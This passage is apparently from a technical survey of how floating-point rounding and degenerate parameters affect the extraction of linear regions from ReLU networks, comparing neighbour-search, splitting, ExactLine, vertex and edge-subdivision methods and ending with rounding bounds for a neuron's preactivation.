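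Stored parameters come from a finite set of numbers, and a finite set also has zero volume. The theorems would therefore remain true even if every network that a computer can store were degenerate. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) demonstrates this kind of gap for automatic differentiation, the procedure that machine-learning software uses to compute derivatives. Earlier theorems had established that automatic differentiation is correct almost everywhere. The paper gives a program that computes x plus a constant and has a ReLU boundary at every machine number. Automatic differentiation computes the wrong derivative for this program at every input the machine can represent.

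For ordinary networks, counting the storable parameter settings gives a better answer than measuring volume. Lee and colleagues show that, for a fixed input and a network with biases in every layer, the network is non-differentiable at no more than a fraction n/|M| of these settings, where n is the number of kinks in the activation functions (one per ReLU) and |M| is the number of storable values. With 1,000 neurons and about 2³² single-precision values, the fraction is at most 2.3e-7. With 8-bit numbers there are only 256 values, so the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. The result concerns derivatives with respect to parameters, not the position of boundaries, but coinciding boundaries also require exact equalities between stored numbers, which become more common as the set of numbers shrinks.

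In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) measured how much exact zeros matter during training by varying the slope that the software assigns to the ReLU at 0. This slope changes a gradient only if some preactivation is exactly zero. In single precision, gradients changed considerably about half of the time. In 16-bit precision they always changed, and in double precision the effect disappeared. The experiment shows that exact zeros, often treated as events of probability zero, are routine at the precision most people train in. Rounding may have created many of these zeros, so the experiment does not measure how often networks would be degenerate in exact arithmetic.

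Many networks also have structure that no random draw would produce:

- Without biases, every first-layer boundary passes through the origin.
- Pruning, which removes connections by setting their weights to zero, leaves a zero row if a neuron loses all its inputs.
- With two inputs, no biases and weights restricted to −1, 0 and 1, only four boundaries are possible: the two axes and the two diagonals. Any five neurons with nonzero weights must include two that share a boundary.
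- To analyse a system over several time steps, Vincent and Schwager place copies of one network end to end. The copies share their weights, so the combined parameters are far from an independent draw.

In neural Lyapunov functions, degeneracy arises from the task itself, because the function must be zero at the origin and, as Yarbrough and colleagues point out, the region boundaries naturally meet there. They designed their enumeration to work without assuming general position. One of their examples has eight hidden neurons and sixteen regions, the number that eight lines through one point produce. Eight lines in general position would produce 37.

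A small random change to the parameters restores general position but defines a different ideal network. This is a serious problem for a Lyapunov function, because random changes to the biases generally move its value at the origin away from zero.

### A neuron and its mirror image

Two neurons with preactivations x and −x are the simplest degenerate pair. As in the network for |x − y|, the pattern (0, 0) has a flat region, which here is the single point x = 0. If the program makes all inequalities non-strict, the pattern (1, 1) also holds at that point. The point's sign sequence has two zeros instead of one, and crossing the point flips both neurons.

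Hand-built networks use the pair ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) to carry a value through a layer unchanged, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, which has slope 1 everywhere. TensorFlow and PyTorch set the slope of the ReLU at 0 to 0, so they return a derivative of 0 for this function at x = 0, as Lee and colleagues note. The affine map of the flat region is the constant 0, so it also has the wrong slope, though its value at x = 0 is right. For ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(−x), the slope is ½ to the left of 0 and 1 to the right, so the computed slope of 0 is not even between the two.

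Lee and colleagues also prove that, when every layer has biases, automatic differentiation gives correct derivatives with respect to the weights and biases wherever the network is differentiable. The theorem does not cover derivatives with respect to the inputs, which make up the Jacobian of an extracted region (the matrix of its affine map). In the example, giving both neurons a bias of 0 satisfies the theorem's condition, but the input derivative at x = 0 is still wrong.

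### Three lines through one point

Three lines in general position divide the plane into seven regions, one of them a triangle. If one line slides until it passes through the crossing point of the other two, the triangle shrinks to that point and six regions remain.

This case is milder than coinciding boundaries, because each line still separates two regions everywhere except at the common point. Crossing a facet flips one neuron, and the search can reach all six regions. However, rounding error can mislead the redundancy test. For example, with the lines x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 0, the region where all three neurons are inactive satisfies x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 and x + y ≤ 0. The first two constraints already limit x + y to a maximum of exactly 0, so the third is redundant, but with no margin. Any upward error in the computed maximum makes it look necessary. The search then crosses it into the region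 x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0, x + y ≥ 0, which contains only the origin. The facets of this flat region lead back to real regions, so the search lists a spurious region but misses no real ones.

### 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in double precision

Suppose a designer chooses three neurons with preactivations x − 0.1, y − 0.2 and x + y − 0.3. On paper, the three boundaries meet at (0.1, 0.2) and there are six regions. None of the constants has a finite binary expansion, so a double-precision program stores these fractions instead:

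- 0.1 becomes 3602879701896397 / 2⁵⁵
- 0.2 becomes 7205759403792794 / 2⁵⁵
- 0.3 becomes 10808639105689190 / 2⁵⁵

The first two stored values, a and b, add up to 10808639105689191 / 2⁵⁵, which exceeds the third, c, by 2⁻⁵⁵, or about 2.8e-17. The ideal network therefore has a seventh region, the triangle x ≤ a, y ≤ b, x + y ≥ c, where only the third neuron is active. The triangle's two shorter sides have length 2⁻⁵⁵, which is also the spacing between doubles near 0.2. No double therefore lies strictly between its lowest and highest y, so its interior contains no point whose coordinates are both doubles.

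In single precision the error has the opposite sign. The sum of the stored 0.1 and 0.2 is 2⁻²⁷ less than the stored 0.3, so the triangle appears on the other side of the crossing point, where the first two neurons are active and the third is not. The design on paper, the single-precision copy and the double-precision copy therefore each have a different set of activation patterns.

Whether a partition should include the triangle depends on what the list is meant to describe. Dropping the triangle hardly affects any output. Inside it, the third preactivation is at most 2⁻⁵⁵, so using the neighbouring map in which that neuron is inactive changes the output by at most 2⁻⁵⁵ times the neuron's output weight. Four pairs of doubles lie on the triangle's edges, but each also belongs to a neighbouring region if the list stores regions as closed polyhedra, so a claim about double-precision inputs alone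 would still hold without the triangle.

But a list presented as the exact partition of the ideal network is wrong without the triangle, because the other six regions do not cover the plane and three of their facets have no neighbour on the far side. The omission can also matter in practice, because one corner of the triangle is the stored point (0.1, 0.2). At that input, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 evaluates in double precision to 2⁻⁵⁴ or 2⁻⁵⁵, depending on the order of operations, so the third preactivation is positive and the resulting pattern is not in the six-region list.

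An exact list of regions must therefore include the triangle. A program can reasonably merge it into a neighbour later if it records the merge and a bound on the error. A program that relies on a tolerance cannot make this choice, because it cannot distinguish the triangle from the empty one on the other side. The largest ball inside the triangle has a radius of about 8e-18, and the same linear program has a maximum of about −8e-18 for the empty triangle. Gurobi's tightest tolerance is over a hundred million times larger than the magnitude of either value.

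### Duplicate boundaries

Two neurons in the same layer share a boundary if the weights and bias of one are a nonzero multiple of the other's. If the multiple is positive, both switch on in the same direction, and if it is negative, one switches on as the other switches off. Either way, a search has to flip them together, and Reachable Polyhedral Marching has a rule for this. Vincent and Schwager report that many of the inequalities they generate for a region are duplicates or redundant.

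A shared boundary can also be invisible in the function. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give a test for networks with one hidden layer. Take all neurons on one hyperplane and write their preactivations as cᵢ·g(x), with the same g for all of them. Let aᵢ be their output weights. The function has no kink along the hyperplane exactly when

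Σ aᵢcᵢ over the neurons with cᵢ > 0 equals Σ aᵢcᵢ over those with cᵢ < 0.

For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), both sums are 1, so the kinks cancel. For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is |x|, the sums are 1 and −1, so the kink remains. Running this test on every hyperplane decides in polynomial time whether the function is affine. Stargalla and colleagues prove that, for networks with two or more hidden layers, deciding whether there is more than one linear region is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist.

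The test needs exact equality, so rounding decimal constants can break it, as it can break concurrency. On paper, x + 0.1 and 3x + 0.3 have the same zero. In double precision, three times the stored 0.1 exceeds the stored 0.3 by 2⁻⁵⁵, so the two zeros are about 9e-18 apart, with no double strictly between them. The ideal network therefore has a sliver region between two hyperplanes that the designer meant to coincide.

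### Dead layers and zero rows

If every neuron in a layer is inactive on some region, the next layer receives only zeros, so each of its preactivations equals the corresponding bias. The resulting inequalities don't contain x, so each is either true everywhere or impossible, like −1 > 0 in the three-neuron network. A program can handle both cases if it checks whether a row of coefficients is zero before dividing by the row's norm, as Vincent and Schwager do.

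A bias of exactly zero causes more trouble. Grigsby and Lindsey describe a case that amounts to the three-neuron network with b₂ = 0 in place of −1. The third preactivation is then ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), which is zero on the entire quadrant x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0. The neuron's "boundary" is two-dimensional, and what happens to the quadrant depends on the convention:

- If a region is a connected piece of what remains after removing all boundaries, the quadrant belongs to no region.
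- If the program closes all inequalities, both 0 ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ 0 hold. The patterns 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1 then have the same full-dimensional polyhedron, and the list contains the quadrant twice.
- If "active" means strictly positive, only 0, 0, 0 remains, and each input has one pattern.

An interior test does not catch the double entry, because both copies have an interior. The search can even reach the region with the wrong activation pattern. In the neighbouring region x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0, neurons 1 and 3 are active and both have the boundary x₁ = 0. Flipping only neuron 1 gives the pattern 0, 0, 1, which no input has under the strict convention. The affine map is still correct, since neuron 3 outputs 0 in either state.

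Hand-built networks often contain neurons whose preactivation is zero on a whole region. Because ReLU(ReLU(y)) = ReLU(y), a neuron in a later layer can pass on a non-negative value unchanged, but its preactivation is then ReLU(y), which is zero on the whole half-plane y ≤ 0. An example network from Stargalla and colleagues contains two such neurons.

Rounding can also hide a zero row or distort one that is nearly zero. Suppose three first-layer neurons each output x for positive x, and a second-layer neuron weights them by 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3, with a bias of −2⁻⁵⁵. With the stored weights, the exact preactivation is 2⁻⁵⁵·(x − 1), so the boundary is at x = 1. A double-precision program that adds the weights from left to right gets a coefficient of 2⁻⁵⁴ and places the boundary at x = ½. After the program divides the row by its length, the row looks normal. The neuron's output is negligible unless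 a later weight is enormous, so the error mostly affects the extracted geometry.

### What flat regions affect

A program can delete all flat regions without changing a continuous function, as long as it stores the others as closed polyhedra. There are finitely many flat regions and each has zero volume, so together they cannot fill any ball. Every point of a flat region therefore lies on the boundary of some full-dimensional region, and by continuity that region's map gives the correct output there. This guarantee does not extend to a controller that picks the action with the largest output, because its choice on the boundary depends on the tie-breaking rule.

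Neighbour graphs are more sensitive. If a flat region separates two half-spaces, a graph built from single flips connects them only through that region. Deleting the region cuts the graph in two unless the program adds a direct edge on which several neurons flip. Gaines and Bi proved that regions have at most 2d neighbours on average, but this bound need not hold for a graph that includes flat regions or edges with several flips.

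A tree with strict tests can have a leaf that only inputs on a hyperplane reach. For |x − y|, the tree first tests x − y > 0 and, if that fails, tests y − x > 0. Only inputs with x = y fail both tests, and they reach a leaf with output 0. The builder can safely prune that leaf if it also removes the second test, because those inputs then reach the leaf that returns y − x, which is 0 when x = y. If the builder deletes the leaf but keeps the test, an input such as (0.5, 0.5) reaches no output.

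### Six meanings of "linear region"

Region counts depend on the definition, and Stargalla and colleagues found six in common use. Two depend on how the network represents the function, and the other four depend on the function alone. They compare the definitions on a six-neuron network for max(−y, min(0, −x)). The function has three affine pieces:

- 0 where x ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0
- −x where x > 0 and y ≥ x
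- −y everywhere else

| Definition | What counts as a region | Flat regions | Neighbours with the same map | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation region | all inputs with one activation pattern | counted | separate | 7 |
| Proper activation region | a full-dimensional activation region | left out | separate | 5 |
| Convex region | a polyhedron in a partition with the fewest convex pieces | left out | merged where the pieces stay convex | 4 |
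| Open connected region | a largest connected open set on which the function is affine | left out | merged | 3 |
| Closed connected region | a largest connected closed set of this kind, with full dimension | can attach to a larger region | merged | 3 |
| Affine region | a largest full-dimensional set with one affine map, connected or not | can attach to a larger region | merged, even if they do not touch | 3 |

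The two flat activation regions are the halves of the x-axis. The positive half shows that a flat region need not mark a kink in the function, since it lies inside the piece where the output is −y. But both neurons that depend on y are inactive at y = 0, so the pattern's map is the constant 0. This map gives the correct value there, but its gradient is (0, 0) instead of (0, −1).

The piece with output −y is not convex because it bends around the origin. It is one open connected region, but it must be divided into two convex regions, and it contains three proper activation regions. For any network, the counts in the table never increase from top to bottom.

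Closed connected regions can include lower-dimensional pieces. In the example, the function is 0 on the positive x-axis, so that half-line belongs to both the region with map 0 and the region with map −y. In another example, which Stargalla and colleagues take from Zanotti, a segment joins two otherwise separate full-dimensional pieces into one region. A closed connected region is therefore not always a union of closed activation regions, and a program that merges polyhedra may be unable to produce it.

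A list of polyhedra from a pattern search normally contains proper activation regions, and a tree with strict tests and no pruning of flat leaves has one leaf per activation region. Published descriptions are not always consistent about what counts as a region. According to Stargalla and colleagues, the survey by Huchette and colleagues includes flat regions in its definition of activation regions but later disregards them. Yarbrough and colleagues define regions as open connected regions clipped to the domain, but they store each one as an intersection of half-spaces, which is always convex. Where the stored pieces differ from the defined regions, the enumeration gives a finer partition. This does not affect a proof that checks every piece, but the number of pieces is then not the number of regions under their definition.

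A program that merges regions with the same affine map needs a rule for when two regions touch. Stargalla and colleagues found that an algorithm published by Wang in 2022 merged activation regions with the same map whenever their closures met, even at a single point, so it did not produce the closed connected regions it was meant to find. They correct this by merging only full-dimensional regions that share a facet, which yields the open connected regions. The program must also compare the maps exactly. If two activation patterns have the same affine map, rounding in the matrix products can make the computed maps differ in the last digit, and a tolerance that ignores this difference can also merge regions whose maps really differ.

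## Do extraction algorithms differ in how they fail?

Extraction algorithms differ mainly in how much of the input space one wrong numerical decision affects. A program that moves from region to region can lose half of the input space through a single wrong comparison, as in the sliver network, while one that cuts up the input space neuron by neuron normally loses only the thin piece where the error occurred. Programs that compute the corners of regions can resolve much smaller regions than a linear-program solver can, but they depend more on general position.

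### Neighbour search

Reachable Polyhedral Marching starts from a single input, which should lie inside a region and not on a boundary. The network's activation pattern at that input is the first entry on a list of patterns to process. For each pattern on the list, the program:

1. computes one inequality per neuron and scales it to length 1
2. deletes duplicate rows and then redundant ones, so that only the facets remain
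3. stores the polyhedron with its affine map
4. works out the pattern on the other side of each facet and adds it to the list if it is new.

The search ends when the list is empty. Vincent and Schwager argue that it finds every region because shared facets connect all of them.

#### Which neurons flip at a facet

Step 4 relies on a theorem about which neurons change state at a facet. Each row is written so that the region satisfies a·x ≤ b. A neuron keeps its state unless its row equals the facet's row or is all zeros, including the constant. For those neurons, the program recomputes the row using the new states of the earlier layers, then picks the state that makes the new row either the reverse of the facet's row or zero.

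The three-neuron network with b₂ = 0 shows why zero rows matter. On the quadrant x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0, all three neurons are inactive and the third has a zero row. Crossing x₁ = 0 activates the first neuron, and the third preactivation becomes x₁. By the theorem, the third neuron therefore activates too, giving the correct pattern 1, 0, 1. Flipping only the first neuron would give 1, 0, 0, whose inequalities hold only on a half-line.

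The theorem requires exact equality, but the program compares rows computed from rounded matrix products. If the comparison is too strict, the program flips too few neurons and lands in a flat region or a sliver. If it is too loose, the program flips too many neurons and skips a sliver, as it did after merging near-identical rows.

Duplicate rows must be removed before the redundancy test because each copy makes the other look redundant. Vincent and Schwager's pseudocode would keep one of two exact copies even without this step, since it leaves rows it has already rejected out of later tests. For near-duplicates, the test result depends on solver error.

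#### The one-flip search

Gaines and Bi use a breadth-first search that flips exactly one neuron at each facet and has no step for duplicates. The search is correct for generic, supertransversal networks, which they assume throughout, but incorrect where two boundaries coincide.

The relaxed redundancy test protects against ordinary rounding but not against slivers. An ordinary facet has open space behind it, so the optimum exceeds the row's original limit by far more than 1e-6, and a small solver error does not change the result. The excess is tiny only when another boundary lies just behind the facet.

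Ties are a smaller weakness. The pseudocode counts a row as a facet even if the optimum only equals the limit, while the paper's appendix requires a strict violation. This makes no difference in a generic network, but when three lines pass through one point, the pseudocode's rule can lead the search into a flat region even without rounding.

Neither search, as published, checks whether a newly reached pattern has any inputs. A wrongly kept row therefore adds a phantom region to the list, and the program then looks for the phantom's neighbours too. This happens to help in the sliver network, because one of the phantom's two rows leads to the right half-line, which the search might otherwise miss. In larger networks, a phantom's neighbours can also be phantoms, so the error can spread.

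#### How far a missed facet reaches

A search that misses one facet can still find the region behind it, because it can usually reach a region by several routes and misses the region only if all of them fail. Gaines and Bi prove that every region of a generic network with d inputs and at least d first-layer neurons has at least d neighbours. In their largest networks with five inputs, regions had an average of 9.80 neighbours.

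This protection is weaker with one input, where each facet is the only way across. A bounded domain can have the same effect. If a boundary cuts off a corner of a square domain, the search can reach the corner piece through only one facet. Errors also tend to occur together, because two boundaries that nearly coincide everywhere can close all the routes at once.

The number of tests also matters. The networks with an average of 9.80 neighbours had 64 hidden neurons and about 5 million regions each. Solving one linear program per neuron in each region means solving about 320 million per network. Most are easy, but a few may be ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data cause large errors in the solution. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* warns that violations can then exceed the tolerance.

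A search that misses a facet ends with an empty list of patterns, just as a complete search does, so nothing indicates that the result is incomplete. If the search stops early, the patterns left on the list show that it is unfinished. Vincent and Schwager note that their program still returns a useful partial result in that case.

### Splitting layer by layer

Other programs start with the whole domain and cut it into pieces. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* describes this as executing the network on a set of inputs instead of a single input. At each neuron, the program checks whether the preactivation takes both signs on the current set. If so, it splits the set along the neuron's boundary. Otherwise, it fixes the neuron's state.

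Tree unfolding makes the same cuts and stores them as tests in a tree. In the typed affine decision structures developed by Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, each inner node tests an affine inequality and each leaf holds an affine map. To add a layer, a program attaches that layer's tree to every existing leaf and substitutes the leaf's map into the new tests. Schlüter bases the method on this composition of functions because it makes the trees modular and easy to extend.

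Unfolding alone cannot leave a hole, because it produces all 2ᴺ leaves and every input reaches one of them. Rounded coefficients may still send an input near a boundary to the wrong leaf. Holes can appear when a program removes infeasible paths, which it must do to keep the tree manageable.

#### A missed split

Suppose a program treats a neuron as inactive on a set where its preactivation has a small positive maximum τ. Below that node, the tree then uses 0 for a neuron output that is really at most τ. If the rest of the construction is correct, the resulting error in the final output is at most τ times the Lipschitz constant of the remaining layers.

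In the sliver network, the program first splits at x = 0. On the positive side, the second preactivation never falls below −1e-7, so with a tolerance of 1e-6 the program may treat that neuron as active throughout. The output is then 1 for every positive x, which is wrong only on the sliver, by at most 1e-7 · 1e7 = 1. The tree still contains the right half-line, which a neighbour search can lose.

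#### A pruned path

Deleting a feasible path is more dangerous. If the builder deletes a branch but keeps its test, some inputs reach no leaf, as in the tree for |x − y|. Such an input causes a visible failure if the tree runs as a controller, but a proof that checks one leaf at a time misses these inputs.

If the builder also removes the test, it must drop the corresponding inequality from every polyhedron stored below that node. Otherwise the list of polyhedra will still have a hole, even though the tree does not.

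A deleted branch near the root may contain thousands of regions. They all lie in the set the program classified as empty or too thin, so the error cannot remove inputs outside that set. If the program prunes only sets whose largest inscribed ball is truly negligible, the missing set is narrow in at least one direction, although it can be very long.

A hole can also arise without any threshold, because the program checks the two branches of a split with separate linear programs. Given the contradictory results that Gurobi describes, a solver can report that a nearly empty set is feasible and then report that both of its halves are infeasible.

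#### Leaves with almost nothing in them

If the builder keeps every doubtful path, it avoids holes but collects leaves that are empty or nearly so. The Lyapunov example of Yarbrough and colleagues has eight neurons and sixteen regions. If all eight boundaries pass through the origin, the origin satisfies every inequality once the program makes them non-strict, so a feasibility test alone keeps all 2⁸ = 256 leaves, even though only sixteen have an interior.

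If m boundaries pass close enough to a common point, that point satisfies all 2ᵐ patterns within tolerance, even if the boundaries do not meet exactly. Later layers can split the resulting leaves again. An interior test with a positive threshold removes most of the surplus leaves, but also any real regions below the threshold.

Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, points out that 2ᵈ⁻¹ regions meet along an edge, so a program that splits each region separately computes the same new corner 2ᵈ⁻¹ times, or four times with three inputs. Rounding can make these results disagree, so a new boundary crosses the shared edge in one region but not in the next. The pieces may still cover the domain, but they no longer fit together facet to facet.

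#### ExactLine

For a network restricted to a line segment, splitting does not require linear programs. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, call the resulting partition ExactLine. Let Qᵢ and Rᵢ be neuron i's preactivations at the two ends of a segment on which the preactivation is affine. The preactivation is zero at the fraction

α = −Qᵢ / (Rᵢ − Qᵢ)

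of the way along. The program keeps the fractions between 0 and 1 and sorts them. For the next layer, it repeats the calculation on each piece and converts the new fractions back into positions on the original segment.

One of their examples is a two-neuron loan-scoring network that takes age and income as inputs. The segment runs from a 20-year-old earning $30,000 to a 30-year-old earning $50,000. Along it, the first preactivation rises from −1 to 2 and the second falls from 4 to −2, so the breakpoints, where they cross zero, are one third and two thirds of the way along. The network is affine on each of the three pieces, so interpolating between the outputs at the ends of a piece gives its map.

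The method must decide numerically whether each fraction lies between 0 and 1 and how to order the fractions. Rounding can shift a breakpoint, or merge or swap two that are close together. However, the pieces still join end to end, so no hole appears and nothing beyond a missed breakpoint is lost. Even in single precision, the method finds the sliver on the segment from −1 to 1, but the second breakpoint moves from 1e-7 to about 1.19e-7, which makes the sliver 19% too wide.

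The conversion back to the input is more error-prone because it divides by the change in a layer's output along the piece. If all neurons in the layer are inactive there, the change is zero and the program needs a separate rule. If the output changes by only 1e-12 from values near 1, double-precision rounding of about 1e-16 makes the new breakpoints uncertain by roughly one ten-thousandth of the piece's length.

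Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the method often takes seconds, even for networks with more than 60,000 units. In an aircraft collision-avoidance network, it found a stretch of "strong left" advice within a range that was otherwise "weak left", which their evenly spaced samples had missed. The method covers only the chosen line, so a thin region beside that line goes undetected.

### Vertices and sign sequences

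In a generic, supertransversal network with d inputs, each vertex of the partition lies on exactly d neuron boundaries. Masden's algorithm computes these vertices instead of solving linear programs over whole regions. For the first layer, it solves the d equations that set the preactivations to zero for every set of d neurons. It assigns these neurons the sign 0 and evaluates the network at the solution to find the signs of the others.

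For each later layer, the algorithm goes through the regions found so far. In each region, it intersects one or more of the new boundaries with enough old boundaries to determine a point, and keeps the point if the signs of the other earlier neurons match those of the region. Replacing the d zeros in a finished vertex's sign pattern with 1 or −1 in every combination gives the sign patterns of the 2ᵈ regions around it.

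#### Why small errors usually do no harm

A computed vertex is slightly off, so the preactivations that should be zero there usually come out as tiny positive or negative numbers. The program ignores their signs because it keeps track of which boundaries it intersected. All other preactivations are non-zero at the true vertex, and they keep their signs if the computed vertex is close enough. Masden concludes that the method finds the correct partition as long as the errors are small compared with the size of the cells.

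The triangle formed by the stored values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 shows the advantage. It is far smaller than a solver's tolerance, but simple double-precision substitution gives the correct signs at all three vertices and so finds all seven regions. This is partly luck, because the subtractions that locate the vertices happen to be exact.

#### Where the argument stops

In the single-precision copy of the same design, the cell is so small that rounding can produce a false zero. At the vertex (0.1, 0.2), the third preactivation should be −2⁻²⁷, but if the program adds x and y first, the sum rounds to the stored 0.3 and the result is exactly 0. The program then has three zero preactivations at a vertex that should have two.

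If it resolves the extra zero as positive, the vertex contributes only patterns in which the third neuron is active. The quadrant x ≤ 0.1, y ≤ 0.2, where all three neurons are inactive, has no other vertex, so it disappears from the list and the empty pattern 0, 0, 1 takes its place. The other regions survive because the remaining two vertices supply their patterns. A tiny cell can therefore cause the algorithm to miss a very large region if that region has few vertices.

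The size at which this happens depends on how the boundaries meet. The condition number of a system of equations limits how much an error in the data can grow in the solution. For example, a condition number of 10¹⁰ can turn an error of 10⁻¹⁶ into one of 10⁻⁶ (Gurobi slide, 2023). Nearly parallel boundaries, which are more likely in deeper layers, produce systems with large condition numbers.

The argument does not cover non-generic networks. If two boundaries coincide, the equations have no unique solution. If more than d boundaries meet at a point, some of the signs the program computes by evaluation should be zero, so rounding determines them. For example, eight lines through one point in the plane form 28 pairs, so the program computes that point 28 times. Each time, rounding can determine the signs of the other six neurons.

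A generic network can also have no vertices. This happens when the first layer has fewer neurons than inputs, because the output is then constant along some direction. The partition still has regions, but a method that builds the partition up from its vertices cannot start unless it adds the sides of a bounded domain.

Masden tested the method on networks with two to four inputs, with weights and biases drawn from a standard normal distribution. Such networks are almost surely generic, so the experiments provide little evidence about structured networks in which boundaries coincide.

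#### Edge subdivision

Berzins's algorithm starts with the vertices and edges of a bounded domain, such as a cube, and adds one neuron at a time. It evaluates the neuron's preactivation at every existing vertex. If the two ends of an edge have opposite signs, the neuron's boundary crosses the edge, and linear interpolation between the two values gives the new vertex. Each two-dimensional face that the boundary cuts should have exactly two new vertices, which the algorithm pairs using sign sequences and connects.

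The only numerical decision is the sign at an existing vertex. All edges that meet there use the same stored sign, so it is consistent across neighbouring regions. A wrong sign at a vertex close to the boundary usually has the same effect as moving the boundary to the other side of that vertex, which may add or remove a small region. The bounded domain gives every region at least d + 1 vertices, so unlike the lost quadrant, large regions do not depend on a single vertex.

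A wrong sign can cause a more serious error on a very thin face. The number of sign changes around a polygon is always even, so a face can never have just one new vertex. But rounding can produce four sign changes where the method expects two. The pairing step then has no correct way to connect the vertices.

Berzins assumes that no existing vertex lies on a new boundary and leaves non-generic arrangements to future work. In one such arrangement, a third line passes through the crossing point of two others, so the preactivation there is exactly zero. A program that treats this zero as negative places new vertices on top of the old one and creates a region with zero area.

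Errors can also build up, because each new vertex is computed from vertices that are already rounded. To check this, Berzins evaluated the neurons that should be zero at each vertex of a network with four layers of ten neurons. The largest value was about seven orders of magnitude smaller than the width of the domain. Berzins calls this test necessary but insufficient, since it measures preactivations, not how far the vertices are from their correct positions. For a neuron whose row has a small norm, a vertex can have a small preactivation and still be far from the boundary.

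The method handles millions of cells in seconds on a consumer graphics card, but Berzins considers it impractical for more than eight inputs, even with small networks.

### Number types and tolerances in the published tools

The documentation of these tools rarely gives enough detail to predict which regions they can resolve. For example, the README for *Neural-Network-Reach*, StanfordMSL's code for Reachable Polyhedral Marching, lists Julia 1.8.2 and, for the runway example, version 3.2.1 of the MATLAB toolbox MPT3, but it doesn't give a number type or a tolerance.

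Gaines and Bi name Gurobi as their solver but do not state a number type or tolerance. If they kept Gurobi's default tolerance, it was 1e-6. The PyPI project page for their Python package, *Relucent*, does not mention either setting. The package computes the centre of a region's largest inscribed ball only on request, so it does not appear to use this routinely as a filter.

Masden's 2022 preprint names PyTorch's linear algebra solver but gives no tolerance in the main text. Berzins also uses PyTorch and doesn't state a number type. PyTorch defaults to single precision, which is consistent with an error seven orders of magnitude below the domain's width. A user who needs to resolve smaller cells should therefore check the number type before relying on the region list.

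Some software makes its thresholds visible, such as mpt4py, a Python library for polyhedra. Its source code lists 1e-6 for removing redundant hyperplanes and 1e-8 for deciding which singular values count as zero, and users can change both at runtime. We can't infer from these values which thresholds MPT3 used in the runway example, but readers need this kind of information to judge an extracted partition.

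The table compares the methods by the decision they make in rounded arithmetic and by the damage one error can do.

| Method | Numerical decision | Possible cost of one error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable Polyhedral Marching | Is a row redundant, and do two rows coincide? | Everything beyond a missed facet, if there is no other route | Near-duplicate boundaries |
| One-flip search of Gaines and Bi | Is a row redundant? | The same | Near-duplicate and coinciding boundaries |
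| Layer-by-layer splitting and pruned trees | Does a set have inputs on both sides of a boundary? | A wrong map or a hole within one subtree | Many boundaries near one point |
| ExactLine | Where does a preactivation change sign along a segment? | A shifted or missing breakpoint | Layers whose output barely changes |
| Masden's vertex method | Which sign do the other neurons have at a computed vertex? | Every region that has no other vertex | Tiny cells and non-generic networks |
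| Edge subdivision | Which sign does a new neuron have at an existing vertex? | A small region added or lost, or a failed pairing | Thin faces and vertices on a new boundary |

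## Why does the running network differ from a perfect partition?

A partition with no extraction error describes the ideal network perfectly, but the running network still has execution error because it rounds after almost every operation. Its outputs therefore scatter around the partition's affine maps, and near a boundary its neurons can be in different states from those the partition gives.

### A slope that turns into a step

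Suppose a network has one input, x, and one neuron in each of two hidden layers. Both neurons have weight 1. The first has bias 2²⁴ (16,777,216) and the second has bias −2²⁴. For x between 0 and 2, both are active and the second computes (2²⁴ + x) − 2²⁴ = x, so the perfect partition has one region there, with slope 1.

In single precision, the numbers from 2²⁴ to 2²⁵ are 2 apart, so 2²⁴ + x rounds to either 2²⁴ or 2²⁴ + 2. With the usual rounding to the nearest number, it rounds down for x up to 1 and up for larger x. The subtraction that follows is exact, so the running network outputs 0 for x from 0 to 1 and 2 for x above 1. The error reaches 1 at x = 1. It is purely execution error, because the weights, the biases and the partition are all exact here.

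Double precision makes the steps smaller but does not remove them. Doubles near 2²⁴ are 2⁻²⁸ (about 3.7e-9) apart, so the output rises in steps of that height. Szász and colleagues show how much precision matters with the input x = 1, for which 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

The steps also make slopes unreliable. Between x = 1 and the next single-precision number, about 1.0000001, the output jumps from 0 to 2, although the partition's slope allows a change of only 1.2e-7. Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that the ideal network's Lipschitz bound does not carry over to the running network, since even two neighbouring inputs can give outputs a whole rounding step apart. A safety margin for rounding therefore has to apply to the output itself, since assuming a somewhat steeper slope is not enough.

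Trained networks have such steps too, though far smaller ones. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed one pixel of an image by up to a millionth and recorded the output. The output fluctuated irregularly, although no neuron's preactivation changed sign. All these inputs therefore lie in one region of the partition, where the output should follow a straight line.

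The tiny steps that rounding introduces can break a yes-or-no property such as monotonicity. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic. In single precision, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

### The rounding bound for one neuron

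A neuron with n inputs computes z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. In the standard model of floating-point arithmetic, each operation returns the exact result multiplied by some 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most the unit roundoff u.

Suppose the program adds the products from left to right and the bias last. The product w₁x₁ then picks up one factor 1 + δ from its own multiplication, n − 1 from the additions of the other products and one from the addition of the bias, which makes n + 1. No other term picks up more. The computed value ẑ is therefore

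ẑ = w₁x₁(1 + θ₁) + … + wₙxₙ(1 + θₙ) + b(1 + θ₀),

where each 1 + θ is a product of at most n + 1 factors. A product of k such factors differs from 1 by at most (1 + u)ᵏ − 1. If ku is below 1, this is at most

γ(k) = ku / (1 − ku).

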